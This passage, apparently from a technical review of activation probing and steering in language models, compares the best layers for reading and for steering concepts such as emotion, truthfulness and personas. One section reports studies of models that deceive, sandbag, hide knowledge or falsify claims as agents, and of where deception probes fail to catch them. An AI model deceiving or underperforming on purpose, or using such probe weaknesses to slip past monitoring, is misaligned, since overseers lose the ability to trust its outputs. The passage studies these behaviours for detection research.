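|---|---|---|---|---|---|
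| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 1.000 | 0.81 | 1.000 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.84 | 1.000 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 1.000 | 0.72–0.75 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 1.000 | 0.82 | 0.993 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 23 | 0.9997 | 0.73 | 0.913 | 0.55 |

In four of the five models, separability is perfect within three layers. This is very different from the profiles for true statements and lying instructions, probably because the comparison here is between two models with different weights. Every layer with altered weights can add a consistent shift to the activations, whereas a difference between two prompts in one model must come from the words. A probe can detect such a shift even if it is tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two averages at layer 1 were about 0.05 apart, while typical activations there had a length of about 31.

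A control experiment supports this explanation. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more variants of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Probes could tell these variants apart too, with a ROC-AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. The difference vector for these variants was nearly orthogonal to the honesty vector, with mean cosines below 0.05, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. But fine-tuning may produce a different difference vector for each pair of models, so the honesty vector could still largely reflect fine-tuning differences unrelated to honesty.

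The transfer results are hard to reconcile. A probe that identified the weights should work on any text, which fits the high scores on MMLU but not the near-chance scores on reworded questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends on the surface wording. However, the original computing environment was lost, so the rewording test may have used variants trained with different settings, and that mismatch could also explain the low scores.

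Steering did not settle whether the direction affects answers. Zolfaghari added the direction to the honest variants at the layer with the best probe, scaling it to one or two times the length of a typical activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, even the smaller length is roughly 600 times the natural gap between the two averages. The share of wrong answers rose from 53 to 80 percent, but subtracting the direction also raised it, to 78 percent at the smaller strength. Many of the replies that Zolfaghari inspected were repeated fragments instead of sentences. The layer was also very early, chosen because its probe score had reached the maximum, and other layers might have been better for steering.

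Zolfaghari calls the trained behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" and does not claim that the models know the right answers, intend to mislead or suppress a true belief. The experiment shows that training on wrong answers leaves a detectable trace, but detecting a model that knows the truth and hides it for a purpose is a different and probably harder problem.

### Deception probes and lies nobody asked for

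Researchers have tried to solve that harder problem by training deception probes on data from the instruction contrast. The best-known example is in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained a probe on simple factual statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this probe reached a ROC-AUC above 0.96 on replies that concealed insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

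There is evidently no standard depth at which to probe for deception. In a reproduction, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) applies the probe after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B (normalized depth 0.28) and scores every token of the reply. For Qwen3 32B, a search over layers and instructions favoured layer 47 of 64 (depth 0.73).

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) measured probe accuracy at every layer on a different task. Qwen models, including versions trained for reasoning, argued for right or wrong answers, and the researchers trained probes on activations at the last token of each argument. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then fell slightly. In the larger models, new probes could still detect deception after tens of earlier probe directions had been removed. Removing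 one direction would therefore be a weak test of whether a model uses this information.

Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the choice of layer and tokens matters by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and selections of response tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance, the layer 2.7 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0, 5.8 and 0.3 percent. The Gemma test covered only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, so the small effect of the layer may not hold in the early or final layers.

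In their main experiments, Natarajan and colleagues used layer 20 and averaged over all response tokens except the last five. Leaving out the end of the reply keeps the probe from relying on whether the completed statement is true. With the original instructions, the probe's ROC-AUC was 0.984 when the model had been told to convince the user of something false about itself, 0.518 on sandbagging, and 0.374 on a set where the situation pressured the model to lie about known facts. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the last score to 0.697, but the researchers picked the best instructions after seeing the test results.

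Probes trained directly on each test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So layer 20 almost always contained information that separated honest from deceptive replies, but a probe trained on instructed lies often learned the wrong direction for detecting it.

The best depth for detecting a lie can depend on the kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on simple lies and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. The table gives the ROC-AUC of the logistic regression probes.

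| Situation | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Told to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Trained to hide that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gives wrong answers to hazardous questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.14 means the probe usually rates the honest reply as more deceptive than the lie. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of denying hazardous knowledge is inverted compared with its representation of a plain fabrication. But because such a denial resembles a refusal, the probe may simply have learned a feature that correlates with honesty in the training examples and with refusal here. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and did no significance tests, so small differences between the columns mean little.

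A high ROC-AUC does not guarantee that a probe will catch most dishonest answers at a low false-positive rate either. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on transcripts of AI agents that used tools under pressure, and reports a ROC-AUC of 0.979 for falsified claims. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent.

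The agents in those transcripts were Gemini models, whose activations were unavailable, so the probe used layer 27 activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the same text. The probe's score therefore reflects how GLM-4.7-Flash represents a deceptive transcript, and it cannot identify the layer at which the Gemini model began to deceive.

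## Emotion in three multimodal models: the best layer to read and the best layer to steer

In the experiments on harm and lying, interventions worked best in middle layers, while the activation difference was largest in later ones. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering directly at every layer of three models that accept text, audio and images. They chose emotion because all three kinds of input can convey it. They conclude that the best layer to read differs from the best layer to steer, and that the best layer to steer is at a similar depth in all three models.

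### How the two curves were measured

Wang and colleagues used 375 samples, 25 for each combination of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) and three kinds of input. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens of a sample. They then whitened these averages, which means transforming them so that all dimensions have the same variance and no two are correlated. Whitening raised the accuracy of assigning each sample to the emotion with the nearest average from between 24 and 40 percent to above 90 percent. Without it, one or two axes of variation dominated the averages for all five emotions.

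The reading curve shows the average accuracy on text of two kinds of probe, one trained on audio samples and the other on images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the main model, the audio probes were about 56 percent accurate on text and the image probes about 57 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

For steering, they computed each layer's difference-in-means vector between an emotion and neutral samples, removed the parts along the two axes of greatest overall variation, and scaled the result to length 1. With v(l) as this direction, the edit is

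h(l) ← h(l) + α ‖h(l)‖ v(l)

At the main setting, α = 0.12, the push is always 12 percent as long as the activation it changes, so late layers do not get a relatively weaker push. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) steers emotion in a speech model and also scales each push to the layer's typical norm. It then shrinks the push with depth, to zero at layer 31, so a layer comparison under that rule would favour early layers.

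An external classifier scored the model's replies to neutral prompts. The steering effect is the average rise in the probability it assigned to the target emotion. The researchers used random directions of the same length as controls. In Qwen, they steered each of the 28 layers separately, with three emotions, two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds, for 16,800 replies.

### Where reading and steering peak

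Steering had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27 of Qwen. It raised the probability most at layer 18 for joy (by 0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040), but the reading curve peaked at the last layer. The table gives the peaks for all three models, with normalized depth in brackets. Wang and colleagues calculate this depth by dividing each layer's index by the last layer's index.

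| Model | Layers | Reading peak | Steering peak | Distance | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 9 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues preregistered two criteria for a dissociation, either of which would be enough: peaks at least five layers apart, or a correlation below 0.30 between the curves. All three models met the first criterion and none met the second. The correlations were positive, so layers that were better for reading also tended to be better for steering.

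The distance between peaks can be misleading when a curve is nearly flat around its maximum. In Qwen, reading accuracy first reaches 95 percent of its maximum at layer 20, which is also the best layer for steering at the main strength. A researcher who instead steered at the layer with the highest reading accuracy would have picked one of the worst layers.

The reading curve is also a narrow measure of how well emotion can be read from each layer, because it comes from probes trained on audio and tested on text. These probes do well where the model represents emotion similarly for both kinds of input. Researchers who choose a steering layer by probe accuracy usually train and test on text, and the accuracy of those probes might peak at a different layer.

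### The logit lens and commitment to a word

To explain why steering peaks before reading, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer and passes it through the model's output stage:

scores(l) = W · Norm(h(l))

Here Norm is the model's final normalization and W is the matrix with one output vector per vocabulary token. The result ranks possible next words as the model would if it stopped at layer l. Weng and colleagues computed refusal evidence this way, and Huan and colleagues used the same idea to find candidate lies in Llama's middle layers.

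In Qwen, the word for the target emotion ranked around ten-thousandth through layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23. Wang and colleagues therefore propose three stages: steering works best at layer 19, reading stops improving at layer 20, and the output word is settled at layer 23. On this account, steering works after the emotion is encoded but before the output word is settled.

The order of the first two stages is uncertain. The steering peak is at layer 18 with the weaker push and layer 20 with the stronger one, and the layer 19 figure comes from combining results. One registered hypothesis required the steering peak to be within four layers of commitment. A peak at layer 19 barely meets that requirement, and a peak at layer 18 would not.

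The lens may also detect commitment later than it occurs, because intermediate layers can represent a word in a form that the output stage can't yet decode. The tuned lens, a variant, corrects for this by learning an adjustment for each layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that it detected answers two to five layers earlier in other models. A shift of that size in Qwen could put commitment before the steering peak.

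Billa's own steering results contradict the claim that steering must come before commitment. He steered models towards single-word answers, such as the next item in a sequence. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, steering worked best at layers 22 to 24, where the logit lens already showed many of the correct answers. The lens showed none in layers 0 to 15. He could steer prompts about London towards Paris at layer 22 but not at layer 13. A trained probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

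The two studies measure different behaviour, which may explain the conflict. Billa measured the probability of one next word, and a late vector can raise that probability directly, as Kazei's refusal direction did. Wang and colleagues scored replies of up to 80 tokens for their overall emotion. Steering after the last layer can affect later tokens only through the words the model picks, so a direction that doesn't strongly favour emotional words will have little effect there.

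### Readability times remaining layers

Wang and colleagues turned their account into a formula with two factors:

steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, a(l) − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

The first factor is how far the reading accuracy a(l) exceeds a minimum θ. The second is the number of layers left before the last layer L, minus a margin τ. Early layers score low because the emotion is hard to read there, and late layers score low because little computation remains for the steering to affect. The researchers fitted θ and τ separately for each model.

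| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The two successes are weak evidence because two adjustable numbers had to match only one peak per model. In Phi-4, a margin of 14 means steering should have no effect after layer 16, and the predicted peak is the last layer before that cutoff. In Qwen, a threshold of 0.54 is close to the reported transfer accuracies of 0.56 and 0.57, so the formula mostly picks the first layer where reading is near its maximum.

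The nine-layer miss on MiniCPM follows from the formula. The second factor can only fall with depth, and the first never exceeds its value at the reading peak, so their product cannot peak later than reading does. If reading peaks at layer 10, no values of θ and τ can predict a steering peak at layer 19. Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a zone that activations must reach before steering works, but they have no separate way to measure where that zone begins.

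### How large the gap is

Steering Qwen at four mid-to-late layers was 26 times as effective as steering it at the single layer that was best for reading emotion. The table shows the results for joy on 30 prompts.

| Layers pushed | Rise in joy probability | 95% interval | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | 0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | 0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
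| 27 | 0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | 0.019 |

When each side of the comparison uses one layer, the ratio is about 7. Both single-layer intervals include zero and they overlap, so this test alone does not establish that layer 18 is better. Any ratio with 0.021 as its denominator is also unstable, because that effect is no larger than a random direction's.

Moving the push from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.13 to the probability of joy, and going from one layer to four adds another 0.40. In absolute terms, these results contradict Wang and colleagues' argument that the position of the push matters more than the number of layers. However, the four-layer condition applies a 12 percent push four times, so its gain could come from spreading the push across layers, from a larger total push, or both.

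The 28-layer sweep is better evidence that position matters, because it used 100 replies per layer for each emotion and strength, and all three emotions peaked between layers 17 and 20. But the effect is mostly on joy. When GPT-5.5 graded replies to 150 prompts under the four-layer push, joy rose by 0.246, while anger and sadness rose by about 0.02.

### Whether steering peaks share a narrow band

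Across the three models, steering peaks at normalized depths of 0.48 to 0.74 and reading peaks at 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an architectural invariant and recommend steering at depths of about 0.5 to 0.75.

That contrast depends on MiniCPM, where joy steering failed to replicate. Steering at four of its layers raised the probability of joy by 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, compared with 0.415 in Phi-4. If steering barely works in a model, the location of its steering peak may be noise. Without MiniCPM, the steering peaks are farther apart (0.26) than the reading peaks (0.19). Other layers might still work in MiniCPM, since *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) warns that testing fixed layers can make steering look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists.

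No single band of layers works best for other concepts either. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the language in which models reply, and the best layers differed between models, model sizes and pairs of languages. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) provide the most useful comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which measured reading and steering at ten depths in three text models. They trained and tested their probes on text. For steering, they added the difference-in-means vector, scaled to 10 percent of the activation's length, or 1 percent in Gemma, whose activations are much longer.

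| Concept | Model | Best depth to read | Best depth to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Here the best layers for reading are close together, while the best layers for steering are spread out, the opposite of the pattern in the multimodal models. The exact best layer for reading matters little, because from a depth of 0.375 onwards the ROC-AUC varied by at most 0.04 for each model and concept. Steering effectiveness varied far more. In Qwen, truthfulness was equally easy to read at depths of 0.44 and 0.63 (ROC-AUC 0.961 at both), but steering was five times as effective at 0.44.

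The difference between concepts may again be partly due to how behaviour was measured. Sadeghi and Becker scored the likelihood of whole answers for truthfulness, but only the next word after "Overall, the experience was" for sentiment. Steering at a late layer can change that word directly, much as in Billa's experiments.

So when many layers have almost equally high reading scores, those scores are a poor guide to the best layer to steer. They can still be useful. In multiple-choice tests, Hundia and colleagues steered at the layer with the highest d′ and got a median of 83 percent of the best layer's improvement.

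### The best direction at a single layer

Reading and steering can also favour different directions within one layer. Sadeghi and Becker tested a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ r

where r is the difference-in-means vector, Σ describes how activations vary within each set, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each set, much like the LDA directions that Mohammad and Bayazıt used for harm. As λ grows, the direction approaches r.

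In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain mean difference than the best direction for reading was. For truthfulness, at a depth of about 0.44, the best reading direction changed answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The model may still use a dimension that is too noisy for reading a concept well. Taking both the layer and the direction from the best probe can therefore weaken steering through each choice.

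### Why a push at one layer can fade

Activations grow with depth, so a change added at one layer becomes weaker relative to them even if later layers leave it unchanged. Later layers can also counteract the change, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews earlier work on self-repair, most of which examines what happens after a component is removed. One explanation is that normalization rescales the remaining signal, and another is that a few neurons offset the effect of components that would otherwise erase it.

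In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (May 2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B as it read short stories and rated their emotions. They added the weights of a happiness probe to the activations at one layer and used probes at later layers to see whether the change lasted. The change was visible at the steered layer but faded within a few layers and did not affect the model's ratings. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the change reached the output.

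The effect did not fade with every vector. Difference-in-means vectors changed the ratings when added at a single layer, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good reading directions are often poor steering directions. Steering at eight layers may also have worked partly because it added more in total.

A probe at a later layer can miss a push that has changed direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) followed vectors trained to improve reasoning and found that the shift from an early push soon became nearly orthogonal to the later layers' own steering vectors. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) found the opposite problem in speech recognizers when they tried to reduce recognition errors by pushing clips from one group of speakers towards another.

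| Model and attribute | Share read as the target group at the next layer | Share at the last layer | Change in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, sex | 8.1% → 99.9% | 39.7% → 40.6% | +0.12 points |
| Whisper, sex | 5.5% → 99.9% | 5.1% → 96.5% | −0.24 points |

Both pushes changed almost every reading at the next layer. The effect of one had vanished by the last layer while the other's remained, but neither changed recognition much. The best layers for reading and steering also varied. For speaker sex in Whisper, the best layer was 9 for reading and 23 for steering. For age in HuBERT, another speech model, the best layers were 13 and 12. The best steering layers are uncertain because the effects are so small.

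Fading complicates the second factor in Wang and colleagues' formula, which assumes that steering is stronger when more layers remain. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests that more remaining layers also give the model more chance to correct the steering, though this is only a hypothesis. That study steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 instead of layer 50 because the model's recovery was easier to observe there.

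### One strong push or several smaller ones

Steering at a single layer can overcome these obstacles if the change to the activation is very large. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models example translations or verb changes with the answers shuffled, then replaced the final token's activation with the one from a prompt with correct answers. Replacing it at one layer produced less than 2 percent of the improvement from replacing it at that layer and every later one. The comparison is demanding because the multi-layer replacement includes the last layer, where copying the activation almost guarantees the right answer.

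Steering at one layer worked, but the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors of natural length had little effect. Successful steering at a layer therefore does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour through a similar change there.

In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared steering at one layer with steering at several while keeping the total size of the pushes equal, which the 26-fold result did not do. They trained vectors that make Qwen3.5-9B use one of seven tutoring moves, such as giving a hint or asking the student to explain a step. For all seven moves, twelve smaller pushes at every second layer from 6 to 28 worked better than one large push at layer 20. Spreading a push across layers therefore seems to help even when its total size stays the same. However, the single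 push may have been too strong to work at its best, since very strong steering made the model less accurate at producing the intended move.

Fawzi and colleagues then removed the vectors in groups of four. Removing those at layers 6 to 12 made six of the seven moves less frequent, but removing those at layers 22 to 28 reduced none. The model has 32 layers, so the most important vectors were at depths of 0.19 to 0.38, well before the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. These vectors were trained, however, and difference-in-means vectors from the same early layers might not work as well.

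## Thirty-eight persona, truthfulness and safety datasets: predicting where steering works

In the emotion experiment, the best layers for reading and for steering were seven to ten layers apart, which suggests that separability is a poor guide to where steering works. Other experiments suggest that it is a good guide. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built steering vectors across the layers of six chat models for 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on persona traits such as agreeableness or risk-seeking, five on kinds of truth and falsehood, and seven on safety topics such as privacy and illegal activities. The vectors steered the models much better when they came from well-separated activations.

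### A signal-to-noise ratio for steering vectors

Bhattarai and Alhanai split each dataset in half and used one half to compute the difference-in-means vector μ at the answer token. They then added λμ to the activations on the other half. Like Braun, they measured steerability by how steeply the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour rises with the strength λ.

To predict the slope, they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

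SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the activations with and without the behaviour, and the trace, Tr, adds up the variances of all dimensions. The ratio therefore counts the spread in every direction, while d′ counts only the spread along the line between the means. If the means are 6 apart and each set has a standard deviation of 2 in each of 100 directions, d′ is 3 but the ratio is 36/(2 × 100 × 4) = 0.045.

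The table shows how closely the ratio tracks steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the layer by subtracting each layer's average from both quantities, which leaves the differences between datasets. They controlled for the dataset by subtracting each dataset's average, which leaves the differences between layers. The last column uses ranks instead of raw values.

| Model | Correlation | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for dataset, ranks |
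|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

So the ratio helps predict both which datasets respond to steering at a given layer and which layers respond for a given dataset. For layers, the rank correlations are mostly well below the ordinary ones, which suggests that a few very steerable layers account for much of the relationship. The ratio may distinguish good layers from useless ones but often misorder similar layers.

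Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. The experiment adds multiples of μ at its natural length, so a vector twice as long moves the activations twice as far for the same λ. It also has four times the squared norm in the numerator of the ratio. On the persona datasets, ‖μ‖² alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models, and in Qwen3-4B it predicted steerability better than the full ratio did (0.67 against 0.58). In the two Llama models, the numerator alone had almost no correlation with steerability (−0.03 and 0.12), while the ratio reached 0.70 and 0.65. Dividing by the spread therefore matters in those models, perhaps because it cancels the growth of activations with depth.

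### Agreement between pairs of examples

Braun found a related predictor at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat, where datasets with a higher d′ were also easier to steer. For each pair of examples he took the difference δᵢ between the activation with the behaviour and the activation without it, then averaged the cosine between these differences and their mean:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(δᵢ, μ)

Across the 36 datasets, those whose activation differences agreed more in direction had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the answer the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, some of the differences were at right angles to the steering vector meant to represent them.

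Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the same measure and got correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 with steerability, almost as high as for the signal-to-noise ratio. The similarity is unsurprising. If the two activations in a pair vary independently around their means, a typical squared difference is ‖μ‖² plus the summed variances, and

agreement ≈ √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

A ratio of 1 then implies an agreement of about 0.71. In practice agreement should be higher, because the two activations share a question, and whatever the question contributes to both cancels in the difference. But the two measures are not independent evidence. More elaborate measures did worse. The intrinsic dimension of the differences (roughly, how many independent ways they vary) had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.39.

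To find out why separation predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known true direction. Each activation was the sum of one target feature and 20 to 120 active background features, and only the target's average strength differed between the two sets. Over 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the true direction. Its correlation with the number of active background features was −0.33, and its correlation with the overlap between features was about zero. They conclude that the ratio predicts steering because it tracks how well μ recovers the behaviour's true direction.

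That 0.91 follows largely from the set-up. In the artificial data, μ misses the true direction mainly because some random variation survives the averaging over n pairs. The leftover has a squared length of about (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)/n, so

cos² ≈ 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With the 400 pairs used in each run, a ratio of 0.005 gives a cosine of 0.71 and a ratio of 0.05 gives 0.97.

Random variation is probably a smaller problem in real data. For most of Braun's datasets, the vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500. An unintended difference between the two sets, such as wording, is a bigger danger because it can raise the ratio while pulling μ away from the behaviour. The artificial data contained no such differences. Bhattarai and Alhanai also acknowledge that an unknown third factor could cause both separation and steerability.

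### Shortlisting layers with d′

Hundia and colleagues used the correlation to shorten the search for a layer to steer. For five behaviours in three models, they ranked 22 layers by d′ and steered at only the top one or the top three. This takes 5 or 15 steered runs per behaviour, compared with 110 for a full sweep. When they tried three layers, they kept the one that did best on validation examples.

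They also tested free text. They got contrasting replies by telling the model in a system prompt to show the behaviour or its opposite, and GPT-4o-mini graded the steered replies. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortlist achieved.

| Task | Activations used to build the vector | Highest-d′ layer | Best of the three highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | answer letter | 83% | 97% |
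| Free text | average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Free text | last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

Some individual results were much worse than these medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, with vectors from the last prompt token, steering at the highest-d′ layer raised the behaviour score from 0.28 to 0.44, and the best of the three layers reached 0.60. The best layer in the full sweep reached 0.97.

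Hundia and colleagues did not compare d′ with choosing a random layer or a fixed middle layer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simpler rule would have achieved. Their sweep started at layer 10, which excluded many of the layers a bad rule might have picked, and trying three layers and keeping the best would help almost any rule.

They then tested whether the same geometry shows if steering worked on a single reply, by passing each reply back through the unsteered model and checking which side of the midpoint between the two training means its activation fell on. In multiple choice, this check agreed almost perfectly with the model's answer for three behaviours whose d′ reached about 5 to 10, but agreement was near chance for survival instinct and sycophancy, whose maximum d′ was about 1.7 to 2.5. In free text, the results were inconsistent however the vector was built. A measure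 that helps to choose a layer on average may therefore not help to check individual outputs.

### TopoSteer and the spread of the differences

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) ranks layers by nearly the opposite property, how much the activation differences vary from pair to pair. It first rescales every dimension at a layer to the same variance. It then treats the difference within each pair of examples as a point and finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines connecting all the points. The layer's score is the total length of this tree, which is greater when the points are more spread out.

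Nguyen and colleagues prove that this score and separability can disagree. If the two means stay fixed and all variation around them doubles, the tree doubles in length, but separability falls because the two sets overlap more. Rescaling adds to the disagreement because when more of a dimension's variance comes from the gap between the means, less is left for the tree to measure. The proof shows that the two criteria can rank layers in opposite orders, but it doesn't show which order is better for steering.

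They compared the methods on six yes–no persona tasks. The baselines include separability alone and LayerNavigator, a 2025 method that adds a measure of agreement to separability. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that fits the persona after steering at one layer. The unit-length version of TopoSteer uses only the directions of the differences, not their lengths.

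| Model | Unsteered | Random layer | Separability | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
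| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

TopoSteer's average advantage over a random layer is only 1.4 points. Nguyen and colleagues also steered at two and three layers together. They count ten wins over LayerNavigator, one tie and four losses in 15 comparisons, using the better of the two TopoSteer versions each time. The standard version alone wins seven, ties one and loses seven.

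The largest gains come from the unit-length version on Qwen-3B, which beats LayerNavigator by 7 to 14 points. This fits poorly with the argument for TopoSteer, which was that other methods ignore how far the differences extend, because this version ignores their lengths too. On the conscientiousness task it chose layers 33 to 35, the last three in the model. Steering this late can change the scores of "Yes" and "No" almost directly, for example by cancelling a bias towards one of them, so the gain may not carry over to longer replies.

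### A search over every layer

A full search avoids these assumptions. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four chat models at every layer for seven behaviours, once in each direction, then tried nine strengths at the nine layers around the best one. The behaviour measure was again the probability of a multiple-choice answer.

| Model | Chosen layers, all seven behaviours |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 |
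| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 |

Within each model, the best layers for behaviours as different as refusal and sycophancy are at most four layers apart. They are at a depth of roughly 0.65 in Qwen2.5 and 0.35 to 0.5 in the other three models. For behaviours like these, a simple alternative to any geometric score would be to run one full sweep per model and reuse the best layer. Neither Hundia and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues include this baseline.

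The chosen settings raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions, compared with 12.5 on the validation questions. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

Raj also limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard benchmarks. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. With a limit of three points, he kept 55 settings, and 40 of them worked and stayed within the limit on new data. He chose each layer before measuring these losses, so another layer might have offered a better trade-off.

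Even a full sweep on multiple-choice questions did not guarantee control over free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy in written replies was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Raj's steering raised hallucination from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions.

### Why separation can predict steering but miss the best layer

Some of the conflict with Wang and colleagues arises because Braun compared datasets, whereas they compared layers. Braun found that some behaviours are easier to steer than others at layer 13, which could be true whatever the distance between the layers where reading and steering work best. But this doesn't explain the whole conflict, because Bhattarai and Alhanai also found a correlation across layers within a single dataset.

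Reading scores and steering effects can correlate across layers even when they peak at distant layers. For example, if six layers had reading scores of 1, 2, 6, 7, 7.5 and 8, and steering effects of 0, 1, 8, 7, 5 and 4, the correlation would be 0.78, as high as those in Bhattarai and Alhanai's table, because both measures are low in the first two layers. But reading would peak at the sixth layer, where steering is only half as effective as at the third. Wang and colleagues' curves had correlations of 0.36 to 0.55. Bhattarai and Alhanai report the layer where the ratio best predicts differences between datasets, which may not be the layer where the ratio is highest.

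The best layer can also depend on the reading measure. Probe accuracy can level off while d′ still changes, and tiny differences in accuracy then determine which layer has the best probe. In Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros's self-harm experiment on Llama 3.2-3B, separation (d′) was highest at layer 14, but the best probe was at layer 27. Choosing the steering layer by d′ would therefore have meant steering in the middle of the network rather than at the end.

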